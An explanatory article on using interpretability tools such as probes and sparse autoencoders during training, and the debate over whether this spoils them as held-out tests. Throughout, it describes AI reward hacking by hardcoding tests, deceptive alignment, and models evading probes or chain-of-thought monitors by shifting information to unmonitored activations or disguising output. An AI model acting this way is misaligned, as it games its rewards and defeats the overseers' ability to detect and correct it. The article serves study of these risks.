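# Designing model internals with interpretability tools during training, and the train/test problem

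## How interpretability tools can enter training

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers have mostly used it on finished models, to work out what they have learned. Some now propose using the same tools during training, so that developers can choose what a model learns internally as well as how it behaves. The name for this, "intentional design", comes from *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 essay by the interpretability company Goodfire. A broader term, "interpretability in training", covers any use of a model's internals to decide how its weights change. The main objection is that a measurement used to train a model is a poor check on that model afterwards.

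### Weights, activations and rewards

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights, which stay the same from one input to the next after training. The numbers it computes along the way for a particular input are its activations. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has its own list of activations, written h below.

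Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output was. For example, a network might have a single weight, equal to 2, which multiplies its input. On the input 3 it outputs 6. If the right answer is 5 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 1. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes, here 2 × (6 − 5) × 3 = 6. A gradient step moves the weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. With a step size of 0.01, the weight goes from 2 to 1.94, and the output falls to 5.82. In a large network, an algorithm called backpropagation computes this rate for every weight at once, working backwards from the loss through the layers.

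Reinforcement learning trains a model on rewards instead of right answers. The model writes several attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rates each one, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) point out in *Features as Rewards* that this method suits code and mathematics because a program can check the answer with little compute, whereas checking the facts in a long essay may take a second model with web search.

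Suppose a developer trains a coding model on tasks that each come with a few unit tests, short programs that run the model's code and compare the result with an expected one. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. When the task is to sort a list, the model sometimes writes a function that returns [1, 2, 3] if the input is [3, 1, 2], because that is the case in the test file. The function can't sort any other list, but it still gets the full reward. This is called hardcoding the tests, and it is a common form of reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the developers did not intend.

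The update does not distinguish the hardcoded function from one that solves the task. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, call this underspecification. Many different networks reach the same score, and the objective does not favor the one that solves the task. Researchers who use interpretability in training hope that the two kinds of attempt look different inside the model even when they earn the same reward.

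### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The simplest tool for finding such a difference is a linear probe. The developer collects attempts that people have labelled as hardcoded or honest, records the activations at one layer, and fits a formula:

score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of numbers as long as h, w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and b is a constant. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of activations per token, but this example uses two. If hardcoded attempts average (3, 1) and honest ones average (1, 2), subtracting the honest average from the hardcoded one gives w = (2, −1). Setting b = −2.5 makes the score zero halfway between the two averages. The average hardcoded attempt then scores 2×3 − 1×1 − 2.5 = 2.5, and the average honest one scores −2.5. A new attempt at (2.5, 1) scores 1.5, which is above zero, so the probe flags it.

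This way of choosing w is called the difference of means. Other methods pick the w that makes the fewest errors on the labelled examples, and Fel and colleagues note that the two choices of w can point in different directions. This matters little for a monitor but can matter a good deal to someone who wants to push on the direction during training.

A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the model's activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that later layers may never use this information, and that a probe may detect something that is only correlated with the property of interest. For example, if all the hardcoded attempts in the labelled set were short, the probe may detect short functions rather than hardcoding.

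Probes also need someone to name the property in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns without labels. An SAE is a second, smaller network that rewrites h as a sum of learned directions, called features, each multiplied by a coefficient. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues give, its training loss is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the coefficients. The penalty favours using few features. For example, the activation (4, 3) equals 4 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1), with coefficients that add up to 7, but it also equals 5 × (0.8, 0.6), with a single coefficient of 5. An SAE that had learned all three directions would tend to use only the last one.

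People or language models then look at the texts on which a feature is most active and guess at a label for it, such as "value copied from the test file". *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) trained an SAE on activations from a model's high-reward and low-reward attempts at reasoning problems and found features that separated the two. The paper also examined the harder question of whether those features measured the quality of the reasoning or the completeness of the solution.

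Neel Nanda's essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* lists several places where readings like these can enter training, and Fel and colleagues give an overlapping list. The routes differ in what training optimises and what it leaves free to change. If a model keeps hardcoding without the tool detecting it, it must do so through the part left free to change.

### A probe's score in the loss

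The most direct method adds a score-based penalty to the loss. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives each token a penalty of max(0, 1 + score), which is zero when the score is −1 or lower. In the example, a hardcoded attempt at (3, 1) gets a penalty of 3.5 and an honest one at (1, 2) gets none. A second term, the KL penalty, keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of the model before training. The paper measures this term on harmless exchanges to preserve ordinary abilities.

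Backpropagation runs through the probe and into the network. Since the probe is a known formula, the gradient gives the exact direction in which to move h. Moving h by (−2, 1), for example, lowers the score by 5. Training here optimises the activations that go with a given text. Fel and colleagues split the gradient of a probe penalty into two parts. The part that flows through the probe changes the score of a fixed piece of text, regardless of which texts the model writes. The weights can therefore shift until the same hardcoded function gets a lower score.

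The probe does not constrain activations to which it gives no weight. Suppose the layer has a third activation that the probe multiplies by zero. The model could store the expected test outputs there, with activations (1, 2, 4), score −2.5 like an honest attempt, and keep hardcoding. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, an essay in favour of interpretability in training, rejects this route for that reason, arguing that gradient descent can rotate one representation far more easily than it can rebuild the circuits behind a behaviour.

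Developers can keep the probe frozen, continue training it after each model update, or fit a new one from scratch each time. A refitted probe would put weight on the third activation, so the model could no longer use that activation to evade the probe. Training would then favor changes that the new probe still cannot detect.

Fel and colleagues also describe a reliance penalty, which targets the model's use of information rather than its presence in the activations. For example, a coding model may have good reason to represent what the tests expect, since it has to read test files, but it should not base its answer on that information. The penalty takes a direction v in the activations h, calculates how much the model's output would change if h moved along v, and penalises the square of that change. The information can therefore stay in h as long as the output does not respond to it. However,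 earlier layers can still move the information to another direction, where the penalty does not apply.

### The score as a reward

In reinforcement learning, the developer can subtract the probe's score from the reward without passing gradients through the probe. If code that passes its tests gets a reward of 1 − 0.4 × max(0, score), the average hardcoded attempt now gets 0 and the honest one still gets 1. Training optimises which attempts the model writes, using a single number per attempt that doesn't indicate which activation to change.

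The activations can still change, because every update alters the weights that produce them. A hardcoded attempt that happens to get a low probe score earns the full reward, and the update reinforces both the hardcoding and whatever made the probe miss it. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* argues that this hardly matters if the probe starts out accurate. For example, if 500 of 1,000 attempts are hardcoded and the probe catches 95% of them without flagging any honest ones, it misses 25. If all 500 honest attempts pass their tests, fewer than 5% of the rewarded attempts are hardcoded, so honest coding should grow much faster than evasion.

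The arithmetic depends heavily on the honest attempts succeeding. If the problems are so hard that only 5 honest attempts pass, then 25 of the 30 rewarded attempts are hardcoded ones that the probe missed. Training then favors hardcoding that the probe doesn't detect, even though the probe is as accurate as before.

### A reward from a frozen copy

The probe can run on a copy of the starting model whose weights stay frozen, instead of on the model being trained. Prasad and colleagues feed this copy the text that the model in training generates and compute the reward from the copy's activations. They used this setup to reduce false factual claims, but it also applies directly to the coding model. The copy processes the submitted function, and a probe on the copy scores the function for hardcoding.

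Training then optimises for text that the probe scores as honest from the copy's activations. Moving information to a third activation in the trained model does not increase the reward, since the probe never reads that model. The model can still change the wording of its answer. It might present its memorised outputs as a lookup table "for common cases", with a comment about speed, and the copy's activations might not represent this as hardcoding. But this disguise is in the text, where a person or another program can look for it. The trained model's own activations may still drift as its weights change, though the reward does not favour any particular drift.

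### Editing activations or gradients

Developers can also leave the objective unchanged and alter the network's computation. Ablation subtracts the component of h along a chosen direction. Ablating (2, −1) from the hardcoded average (3, 1) leaves (1, 2), which is the honest average, so the later layers receive the same input in both cases and cannot use the difference to produce an answer. Training then optimises the ordinary task loss with that direction removed. If the data strongly reward hardcoding, the network can again use the third activation.

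Steering adds a direction to h instead. One version, preventative steering, adds the *unwanted* direction during fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) and stops adding it when training ends. The reasoning is that the added direction already supplies what the model would otherwise learn from the data, so training builds less of it into the weights.

Interpretability tools can also be applied to gradients. In one example, Goodfire's essay uses a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate, and estimates how strongly training on that text would affect each SAE feature. The calculation takes the dot product of each feature's direction with the gradient at a layer, weights the result by how active the feature is, and averages over the text. For a coding attempt, the list of affected features might include both tidy string handling and copying from the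 test file, and the developer would want to keep only the first. Goodfire says that simply deleting the unwanted part of the gradient fails because the model learns another way to express the concept, but that other algorithms do work. Barez and colleagues describe gradient routing, which sends the updates for a chosen concept to a set region of the network so that developers can later switch that region off. The rest of the network can still learn anything the routing misses.

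### Choosing data, or rewinding the run

The least direct way to use interpretability tools in training is to select or label the training data. Developers can score each candidate example with a probe and drop the ones it flags, or use the scores to label which of two answers the model should prefer. Barez and colleagues also report using SAEs to filter single tokens. When developers only filter, the model trains on the remaining data with an ordinary loss. Any hardcoded example that the probe missed can still teach hardcoding, and data can carry traits that a reader would not notice. The survey cites an experiment in which a model picked up another model's hidden bias from sequences of numbers.

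Developers can also use a model's internals to decide when to stop a training run. A comment under *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* sketches how this could work for reward hacking. Developers track an internal measure of reward hacking during the run. When it rises, they halt, find the tasks on which the model has suddenly improved, and read its answers. They then repair the tests that allowed the hack, rewind to a point before the rise, and resume. No update trains the model against the measure, so a hack that the measure cannot detect would have to arise by chance. However, if developers keep rewinding until the measure stays flat, they still select for a run in which it detects nothing, whether the model has stopped hacking or the measure has missed the hack. Barez and colleagues describe a similar loop and found no published system that runs it end to end at scale.

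### The train/test problem

Machine learning researchers fit a model on a training set and measure it on a test set of examples it wasn't trained on, because a large network can memorise its training examples and score perfectly on them without learning anything that generalises. The developer discovers that the sorting function is hardcoded when it passes the tests used in training but fails on ten new lists. If she adds those ten lists to the training tests, the model can hardcode them too, and she will need new lists to check it.

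The same applies to a detector, which is any tool that scores a model for an unwanted property. Once developers have trained a model against a detector, or something like it, a low score may mean that the model has stopped hardcoding or that it now hardcodes in a way the detector misses. Developers cannot tell which from the score alone. This loss of independent evidence is the train/test problem. The objectors want to protect held-out tests, which are detectors that have played no part in training, from this problem.

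*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) treats the worry as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. Researchers usually call it obfuscation when training lowers the score but leaves the behaviour in place. Fel and colleagues prefer "circumvention" because a gradient has no intention to hide anything.

How much evidence is lost depends on where the information moved. In the example, the old probe does not read the third activation, but a new linear probe fitted to the trained model would easily find the information there. If the information had moved into a nonlinear pattern, a linear probe might miss it and a more flexible probe might find it. Fel and colleagues grade monitoring by how much of the original probe must change to make the property readable again: nothing, its direction, its type, its layer, or the model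 it runs on.

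## The case for designing model internals during training

Goodfire's proposal starts from a criticism of current model training, which Tom McGrath, the company's chief scientist, describes as guess-and-check in his February 2026 essay for the company. Developers choose data, rewards and settings, train a model, evaluate it, change whatever seems to have gone wrong, and train again. They learn the effects of a choice only after the run, and only if an evaluation happens to cover them.

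Goodfire's 2025 essay *On Optimism for Interpretability*, which already used the phrase "intentional design", gives the example of a ChatGPT update that OpenAI released in April 2025. The update made the model flatter users and encourage impulsive decisions. Expert testers had noticed before the release that the model felt "off", but they had no good way to trace that impression to a change inside the model. The problem became clear only when users complained.

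### Open and closed loops

McGrath borrows the distinction between open-loop and closed-loop systems from control theory. A heater on a timer is open-loop because it runs for an hour whether the room is cold or hot. A thermostat closes the loop by measuring the temperature and adjusting the heating. Training is mostly open-loop in this sense. Developers watch the loss during a run and can stop the run, but the loss doesn't show what the model is learning from a particular example.

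To guide training with feedback, developers would need a way to observe how an update is changing the model and a way to adjust that change. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, McGrath said that interpretability could let them observe it. Intentional design would then shape what the model learns from each piece of training data.

Developers have reason to design a model's internals directly because the model learns several things at once from every text. Goodfire's essay lists word frequencies, strings to memorise and concepts that happen to occur together. Some of these side lessons matter a great deal. In work on "emergent misalignment", Owain Evans and colleagues trained models on bad code and found that the models became malicious in general, which few people would have predicted from reading the code. Developers now try to counteract unintended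 lessons with large and varied datasets, which is expensive and works only for the lessons they anticipate. Controlling what a model learns is even harder in reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training text as it goes.

At present, a developer can either accept any algorithm that gives the right outputs or write the program by hand. McGrath wants a practical option between these two. He expects most of the early benefit to come in post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, because the model has formed most of its concepts by then and interpretability tools can detect them.

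### Dividing up a gradient

Goodfire gives the example of a maths text written in pirate speech. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths but also learns to talk like a pirate all the time, and ordinary training provides no way to teach it only the maths.

McGrath's first step is the estimate for each SAE feature, which in symbols is:

effect on feature i = average over tokens of aᵢ × (dᵢ · g)

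Here aᵢ is the feature's activation at a token, dᵢ is its direction, and g is the gradient at that layer. The table below flips the sign of g so that it points towards lower loss, and a positive result means that training favours the feature. The numbers are invented and cover four tokens of the text "Arr, 3 plus 4 be 7, matey". The gradient at each token comes largely from predicting the next word or number.

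| Token | Next word or number | Maths feature: aᵢ × (dᵢ · g) | Pirate feature: aᵢ × (dᵢ · g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arr | 3 | 0 × 0.1 = 0 | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 |
| 4 | be | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 0 × 0.8 = 0 |
| be | 7 | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 | 2 × 0 = 0 |
| 7 | matey | 2 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.4 |

An ordinary update applies both effects, 0.5 for maths and 0.4 for pirate speech. To keep the maths and drop the pirate speech, the developer needs an update whose effects are 0.5 and 0. McGrath suggests she might also reverse the second effect, to −0.4, so that training on pirate texts makes the model talk *less* like a pirate. His list for the example also includes encouraging language and "transitional phrases beginning with So", which nobody set out to teach.

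The second row of the table shows a weakness of the formula. The model predicted "is" after "4" and the text has "be", so the gradient pushes hard towards pirate speech, with the largest inner product in the table. But the pirate feature is inactive at that token, so the formula gives zero. It measures how much the loss would fall if a feature's *present* contribution grew slightly, so it can miss a concept that the model would learn from the data to use somewhere new. McGrath calls the method "somewhat hacky" and says the field needs much better ways to interpret gradients.

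He also concedes that a developer could solve the pirate problem by ordinary means, such as generating maths solutions without the pirate speech. The decomposition is attractive because it works on one example at a time, inside the training loop, and needs no new data.

### Why deleting the pirate direction fails

Goodfire found that deleting the pirate part of the gradient fails. In this method, the developer replaces the gradient g with g − (g · d)d, where d is the pirate direction scaled to length 1, and lets backpropagation continue. The data still favour pirate speech, and components throughout the network can support it.

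A toy model shows how editing gradients can fail to stop a model from learning a trait. Let z = u + v be the model's tendency to talk like a pirate, where u comes from the layers before the edited one and v from the layers after it. The training text sets a target of z = 1, so the loss is (1 − z)². Starting from zero, ordinary training raises u and v together until each reaches 0.5. Now suppose the developer deletes the part of the gradient that would have changed u. Backpropagation runs backwards from the loss, so the later layers get their gradient before the edit happens, and v climbs to 1. The model ends up with the same tendency to talk like a pirate, though learning takes about twice as long.

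McGrath calls this "fighting backprop". The alternative is to change the training problem so that the gradient no longer points towards the unwanted behaviour. Suppose something outside the weights supplies the pirate speech during training, so that z = u + v + c with c = 1. The loss is then zero from the start, so the gradient doesn't push u or v to grow. When training ends, the developer removes c and the model's tendency to talk like a pirate returns to zero.

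Inoculation prompting is McGrath's favourite existing example. During training, developers add a sentence to the prompt that allows the unwanted behaviour. For example, they might tell a coding model that it may write code that only passes the tests. If the model then hardcodes answers, the prompt already accounts for this, so training is less likely to make hardcoding a general habit. Developers leave the sentence out when people use the model. Preventative steering works similarly, but developers add a direction to the model's activations instead of a sentence to the prompt.

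However, inoculation prompting is still open-loop, because it puts the same sentence in front of every example, including those that have nothing to do with hardcoding. In intentional design, developers would read the gradient first and choose an intervention to fit it. Goodfire's February essay said that algorithms for this existed and named several published methods as inspiration, but did not describe an algorithm that selects from the list of features. McGrath and Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, told The Cognitive Revolution that the company was holding some work back. They gave commercial reasons, and McGrath added that he wanted to be able to back out if a technique turned out to be dangerous. These reasons are understandable, but outsiders could not check the claim that the algorithms existed.

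### Feedback in words, and a constitution

McGrath expects two large benefits if the selection can be made to work. The first is learning from feedback in natural language. When a person marks one of two answers as better, the label carries at most one bit of information. An expert who explains what is wrong with an answer provides far more, but ordinary training uses almost none of it.

Suppose a reviewer reads the coding model's hardcoded sorting function and writes, "The function copies its output from the test file." In ordinary reinforcement learning, this comment becomes a reward of 0, and the update makes the whole attempt less likely, including the sensible variable names and the correct handling of empty lists. With a labelled gradient, a language model could match the comment to the features for copying from the test file and direct the update at those features. Compiler errors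 could be used as feedback in the same way.

McGrath hopes this will eventually save computing power. If a model learned from one example what now takes a hundred, developers could use a hundred times as much computation on that example without increasing the total. But he says some current versions add substantial overhead.

The second benefit concerns alignment, which means getting a model to have the goals and values its developers intend. A language model would watch the gradient for every example and use a written constitution to decide what the trained model should generalise from it. In the existing method called Constitutional AI, a model uses written principles to judge outputs, and training then uses those judgements as usual. In McGrath's version, the constitution would govern backpropagation itself. If the constitution described a truth-seeking assistant, the watching model could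 infer that flattery in the preference data should be left out, even without a rule about flattery.

On the podcast, McGrath raised a complication with this example. To flatter someone, a model has to represent what that person wants to hear, and it needs much the same ability to understand an unclear request, so suppressing that ability would make the model worse at its job. The watcher would have to prevent only the ability's use for flattery, which means intervening on a circuit (several features working together) rather than one feature. According to Goodfire's essay, the field is only beginning to understand circuits well enough to do this. The scheme also depends on the watcher's judgement, and a watcher with poor values or misleading labels would repeat its mistakes on every example.

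### The motives behind good outputs

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, posted by williawa in March 2026, makes the more basic argument that current methods all define what a good output is and then train the model to produce it. They don't guarantee anything about the internal process behind the output.

Two coding models can submit the same code on every training task for different reasons. One may have learned to solve the task, while the other has learned to do so only when someone might check, and would otherwise hardcode the answers. A reward that depends only on the code must give both models the same score, however careful the grader is, even though they will behave differently later when nobody checks.

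In the second case, which researchers call deceptive alignment, the model behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal. The essay argues that a sufficiently capable model would find high-scoring outputs useful for almost any goal, so bad motives would not lower its scores. Training therefore needs a signal from inside the network to favour the first model over the second.

The essay argues that setting a model's goals directly is far beyond anyone's present ability. Finding a direction that becomes active when a model is reward hacking is also hard, but much easier than rewiring the model. Developers would therefore use that direction's activation as a training signal and leave the rewiring to gradient descent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, has warned that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts that are harder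 to detect. The essay accepts this warning but argues that methods differ greatly in how much they reduce bad thoughts and how much they make them harder to detect.

Sympathisers disagree about when to do this. One commenter suggests waiting until a detector has lost most of its value as a held-out test, since there is then little to lose by training against it. The author would rather start early, arguing that good motives may persist once they form and that a weaker model is easier to shape.

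The argument shows that outputs are not enough to identify a model's motives, but not that today's internal readings can identify them. A probe needs labelled examples, and researchers can't use outputs to label the two coding models. They can train other models to have known bad motives and fit a probe to those, but the probe may not detect motives that arose by accident. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that he wouldn't currently recommend using these techniques to make a model less deceptive.

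### What Goodfire has shown

Goodfire's first demonstration, alongside the February essay, was Prasad and colleagues' experiment on false factual claims, in which a probe read a frozen copy of the model. In June 2026, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues) reported a more direct test of choosing what a model learns. The experiments mainly used Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as preferred. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

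Their starting point is a standard result about training with a reward r and a KL penalty of strength β. The best possible model satisfies

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

Suppose β = 1 and two answers are equally likely and equally correct, but one has emojis, and raters' taste for emojis adds 0.7 to its reward. Since exp(0.7) is about 2, training makes the emoji answer twice as likely as the plain one. Bhalla and colleagues want to remove that 0.7 and keep the reward for being correct, which they call "explaining away" a concept. They compare four ways to do it:

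- drop the data in which the concept accounts for the preference (data filtering)
- ask for the concept in the prompt (inoculation prompting)
- add the concept's direction to the activations (activation steering)
- subtract a score for the concept from the reward (reward shaping)

A developer first has to know which concepts to remove. To predict what DPO would change, the team grouped SAE features into clusters and compared how active each cluster was in preferred and rejected answers. They then ran DPO and measured how the model's own answers had changed. The predictions matched the changes with an R² of 0.9 for broad characteristics of the answers, where 1 would be perfect, and 0.58 for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt. These figures are impressive, but the predictions and the measurements both relied on SAE features, so both missed anything the SAE failed to represent.

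The team also checked some predictions in other ways. After finding pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a dangerous request framed as fiction, they used standard safety benchmarks to confirm that DPO made the models more compliant. Ai2 (2026), the institute that published Dolci, also describes a cluster of fan fiction about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond. Training on Dolci made Ai2's Olmo model more willing to write such stories, a change no one would have thought to test for. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), at Zhejiang University, independently proposed another way to predict unintended behaviour before training, which is to inject a dataset's average internal representation into a model and look for biases. The diagnostic half of Goodfire's programme looks fairly strong.

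The results for *changing* what the model learns are more mixed. In a controlled test, Bhalla and colleagues altered the answers to 5% of the training prompts to teach a model unwanted traits. One was a habit of mentioning goblins, which then appeared in about half of the model's answers on one set of prompts. The interventions substantially reduced these traits, though filtering out individual tokens worked less well for diffuse ones such as cheerfulness.

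In a second experiment, they tried to suppress bold text, dashes, emojis, horizontal rules and tables one at a time. Suppressing one kind of formatting usually suppressed the others as well. For example, a linear probe for bold text behaved more like a probe for any fancy formatting. SAE features were more selective but removed less, perhaps because the SAE had split "bold" into several narrower features and the intervention caught only some of them. This is the pirate problem in a realistic setting, and it suggests that when a model learns several related lessons from the same data, it will be hard to remove one without affecting the others.

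Reward shaping worked best on the safety problem. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting, McGrath's main example of not fighting backprop, gave no consistent improvement, and the team dropped it from the results. Activation steering did badly at first. When the team steered the preferred answers towards refusal, training weakened the effect of the refusal direction. Steering the *rejected* answers worked better, which fits the principle of not fighting backprop, since the added direction then accounted for the refusals that the model was learning to avoid from the data.

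The methods worked least well on behaviour confined to one context. After DPO, the model praised users who sent it pseudo-profound physics questions, occasionally wrote fan fiction, recognised test questions by their source, and made up links on sensitive topics. The best intervention reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in links was statistically significant, and Goodfire's own account, *Predictive Data Debugging*, describes even that as partial. Filtering out the fan fiction examples didn't stop the model from writing more of it after DPO. The team suspects that a larger cluster of similar stories in an earlier stage of training had already taught the behaviour, and that related examples in the DPO data then strengthened it.

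None of these experiments closes the loop in McGrath's sense. The team analysed the data, chose an intervention and trained with it, which is better-informed open-loop control. No model with a constitution chose among the parts of each gradient. Goodfire has announced a platform called Silico that offers the data analysis to customers, and plans to add automatic rewriting of bad examples and live views of which concepts a run is strengthening. In the long term, Goodfire wants developers to write a specification in ordinary language and use the tools to determine what data to train on. The company sells this work and ran the main experiments itself, so independent replication would be valuable. Ai2 makes replication easier by publishing the necessary data, training recipes and intermediate models.

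### The unlabelled part of the gradient

The day after Goodfire's essay appeared, Benson (2026), in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, asked whether the company was managing the risk that training against an interpretability tool degrades the tool. One commenter replied that choosing among the components of a decomposed gradient would help only if developers could identify and correctly interpret *all* of them, and that since they can't, the training pressure goes into the parts they don't understand.

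Interpretability tools give an incomplete picture of a model's internals. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs activations imperfectly, and many of its features have vague or wrong labels. McGrath adds that some concepts do not lie along single directions. The days of the week, for example, tend to form a loop in the activations, and an SAE covers the loop with separate features. A developer who changes the feature for Monday may leave the one for Tuesday unchanged.

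The toy model from earlier shows when the objection holds. Let u now be the part of the pirate tendency that the SAE labels correctly, and v the part it misses. If the developer deletes the labelled part of the gradient, v rises to 1. This is worse than ordinary training, because the model is just as piratical but the SAE no longer detects it.

If she supplies the pirate speech from outside, with c = 1, training puts no pressure on u or v, and she doesn't need to know where v is. This is the best reply to the objection, and it explains why McGrath cares so much about not fighting backprop. But it works only if c covers the whole behaviour. If the prompt or the added direction supplies only 0.8, training will still push the model to learn the remaining 0.2, partly through v. Reward shaping has the same problem, because the model is still rewarded for any part of the unwanted behaviour that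 the score doesn't measure.

The model still learns any lessons that no one has noticed, just as it would without the intervention. This is no worse than current practice, unless developers come to trust a list of features that leaves those lessons out.

The size of the gap probably varies a lot between behaviours. Bhalla and colleagues could count emojis and bold text with a simple search, so they knew how much formatting remained regardless of what the SAE registered, and the same goes for pirate speech. A developer who used these methods on a model's motives would have no such count, because the outputs don't reveal the motives, which is why she would read them from the internals. She would need another internal tool to find what the first one missed, and that tool would still have to work after the training.

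## The case for keeping interpretability as a test

Critics of training on internals agree that a model's outputs can't reliably reveal its motives. They conclude that developers should keep the tools that might reveal those motives out of training, and use them only to test whether other methods have worked.

### From unreliable outputs to a held-out test

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that developers can't rely on talking to a model, because deception is the behaviour they are looking for. He compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may be informative but isn't reliable. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about more capable systems in *AGI Ruin* (2022), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) publishes in a revised version. He argues that a system that understands its situation can choose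 its outputs to mislead people, even about whether it has that understanding.

In the same essay, Yudkowsky warns against training on a detector of bad thoughts: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He does not say how much of the pressure removes bad thoughts and how much makes them harder to detect. If nearly all of it made the coding model honest, losing the probe might be worth it, but we can't tell from the probe's score whether that happened.

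Amodei argues that human feedback, Constitutional AI and similar methods should serve as the training set, and interpretability as the test set. He says developers should therefore be very hesitant to train production models on features or circuits, because this "destroys the independence of their signal". He also warns against consulting the test too often during one production run and then adjusting the training, because each consultation leaks a little information, though much more slowly than direct training does. This second warning qualifies a comparison in the main text of his essay, where developers scan a model as a doctor scans a patient, treat the problem, and scan again. Both warnings concern high-stakes production models, so they leave researchers free to experiment.

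Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, put the rule more strictly in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), and his title has become a common name for the objection. Suppose an AI produces an output X by a method M, and people can study M with a technique T. He argues that developers should train only on X, never on M or T, because they use T to find out whether the model is misbehaving. He was responding to OpenAI's experiments with chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. In those experiments, a model trained against a monitor of that text learned to cheat without showing its intent there.

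Mowshowitz counts indirect pressure too. Even if a monitor flags hardcoded answers and developers only repair the tests that allowed them, the repaired tasks may steer the model towards hardcoding that the monitor misses. OpenAI raised this possibility but had not found evidence of it at the time. A literal ban on indirect pressure would make the monitor pointless, since developers run it to act on the results. Mowshowitz seems to want developers to ration it, because he calls the pressure that such a tool can supply precious and tells them to use it wisely.

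### Checking further upstream

This rule protects internals more than outputs. In a comment quoted in the essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Bronson Schoen explains why. A model's activations give rise to its chain of thought, which leads to its answer. Developers who train on the answer can, at least in theory, still inspect the chain of thought and then the activations. If they train on the activations and the warning signs disappear, the obvious possibility is that the model has learned to obscure its activations, and there is no earlier stage to inspect.

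If the developer rewards the coding model only for passing unit tests, she can still check its reasoning for mentions of the test file. If she also penalises those mentions, she can still probe its activations. If she penalises the probe's score too, a model that passes all three checks could be honest or could just have learned to pass them.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests that training on the upstream stages may not always be a mistake. If developers used only internal detectors in training, they could keep the chain of thought and the final behaviour for testing. This would work for misbehaviour that eventually shows up in what a model writes or does, but it would not help much with the case that worries Amodei and Yudkowsky, in which the model behaves well whenever someone might be checking.

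### Nanda's reply and the burden of proof

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, warns against "an isolated demand for rigor", a standard that critics apply to only one method. All training optimises some proxy for the behaviour developers want, such as a high rating for a helpful answer or a passed unit test for working code. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he writes that by current convention, optimising behaviour is fine, optimising the chain of thought is bad, and nobody bothers with the internals. He sees no fundamental reason to treat them differently and thinks that whether to optimise each one depends on facts nobody yet knows.

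Schoen answers that developers can train on an imperfect proxy as long as they keep an independent detector to check whether it has gone wrong. He also thinks AI companies have the burden of proof the wrong way round, because they assume that a method causes no obfuscation until someone shows that it does. He expects that if training against an internal detector appeared to cure reward hacking, companies would use the technique even if nobody had a held-out detector they were confident in.

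Nanda replied that "held-out detector" covers many different tools, which may not all fail together. He also thought outsiders could easily test whether a published method causes obfuscation, and he would probably give the job to a junior researcher. But he would want to know whether the method had failed at its purpose, and whether the tool it broke had been useful. He doesn't trust any existing lie detector, and he thinks the only important use of model internals so far has been probes that catch misuse.

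This is a good reply to anyone who treats today's probes as a safeguard, because developers lose little by spoiling a test that doesn't detect much. It is a weaker reply about the future, because improved tools will be less useful on models that have already been trained against similar ones.

The same disagreement continues in the comments under *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* One commenter accepts that good behaviour in training is only a proxy for good behaviour when the stakes are high, but still wants at least one held-out test, with no training on anything remotely similar. The essay's author replies that parents rarely avoid teaching children how to behave just to check whether the rest of the upbringing worked, but concedes that the analogy isn't clean. Another commenter says that a developer who gives up held-out tests entirely should admit to being in an emergency.

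### Discarding models that fail

Matt MacDermott argues that using a detector to reject finished models is very different from training against it. In his example, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also discusses, a developer has a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model. She also has an alignment test that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass. The test is easy to evade, because a small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would make it pass while leaving it misaligned.

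Suppose she adds to the training loss a penalty for failing the test. Training then nudges each misaligned model into a nearby version that passes but is still misaligned. If she tries 100 ideas, all 100 models pass and only 10 are aligned, so passing doesn't help her identify the aligned ones. MacDermott calls this outcome likely rather than certain, since nobody can be sure what path training will take.

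Now suppose she leaves the test out of training, runs it at the end, and throws away any model that fails. The test passes 9 of the 10 aligned models and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones, so half of the models that pass are aligned. She needs an average of 5.6 training runs to get one model that passes.

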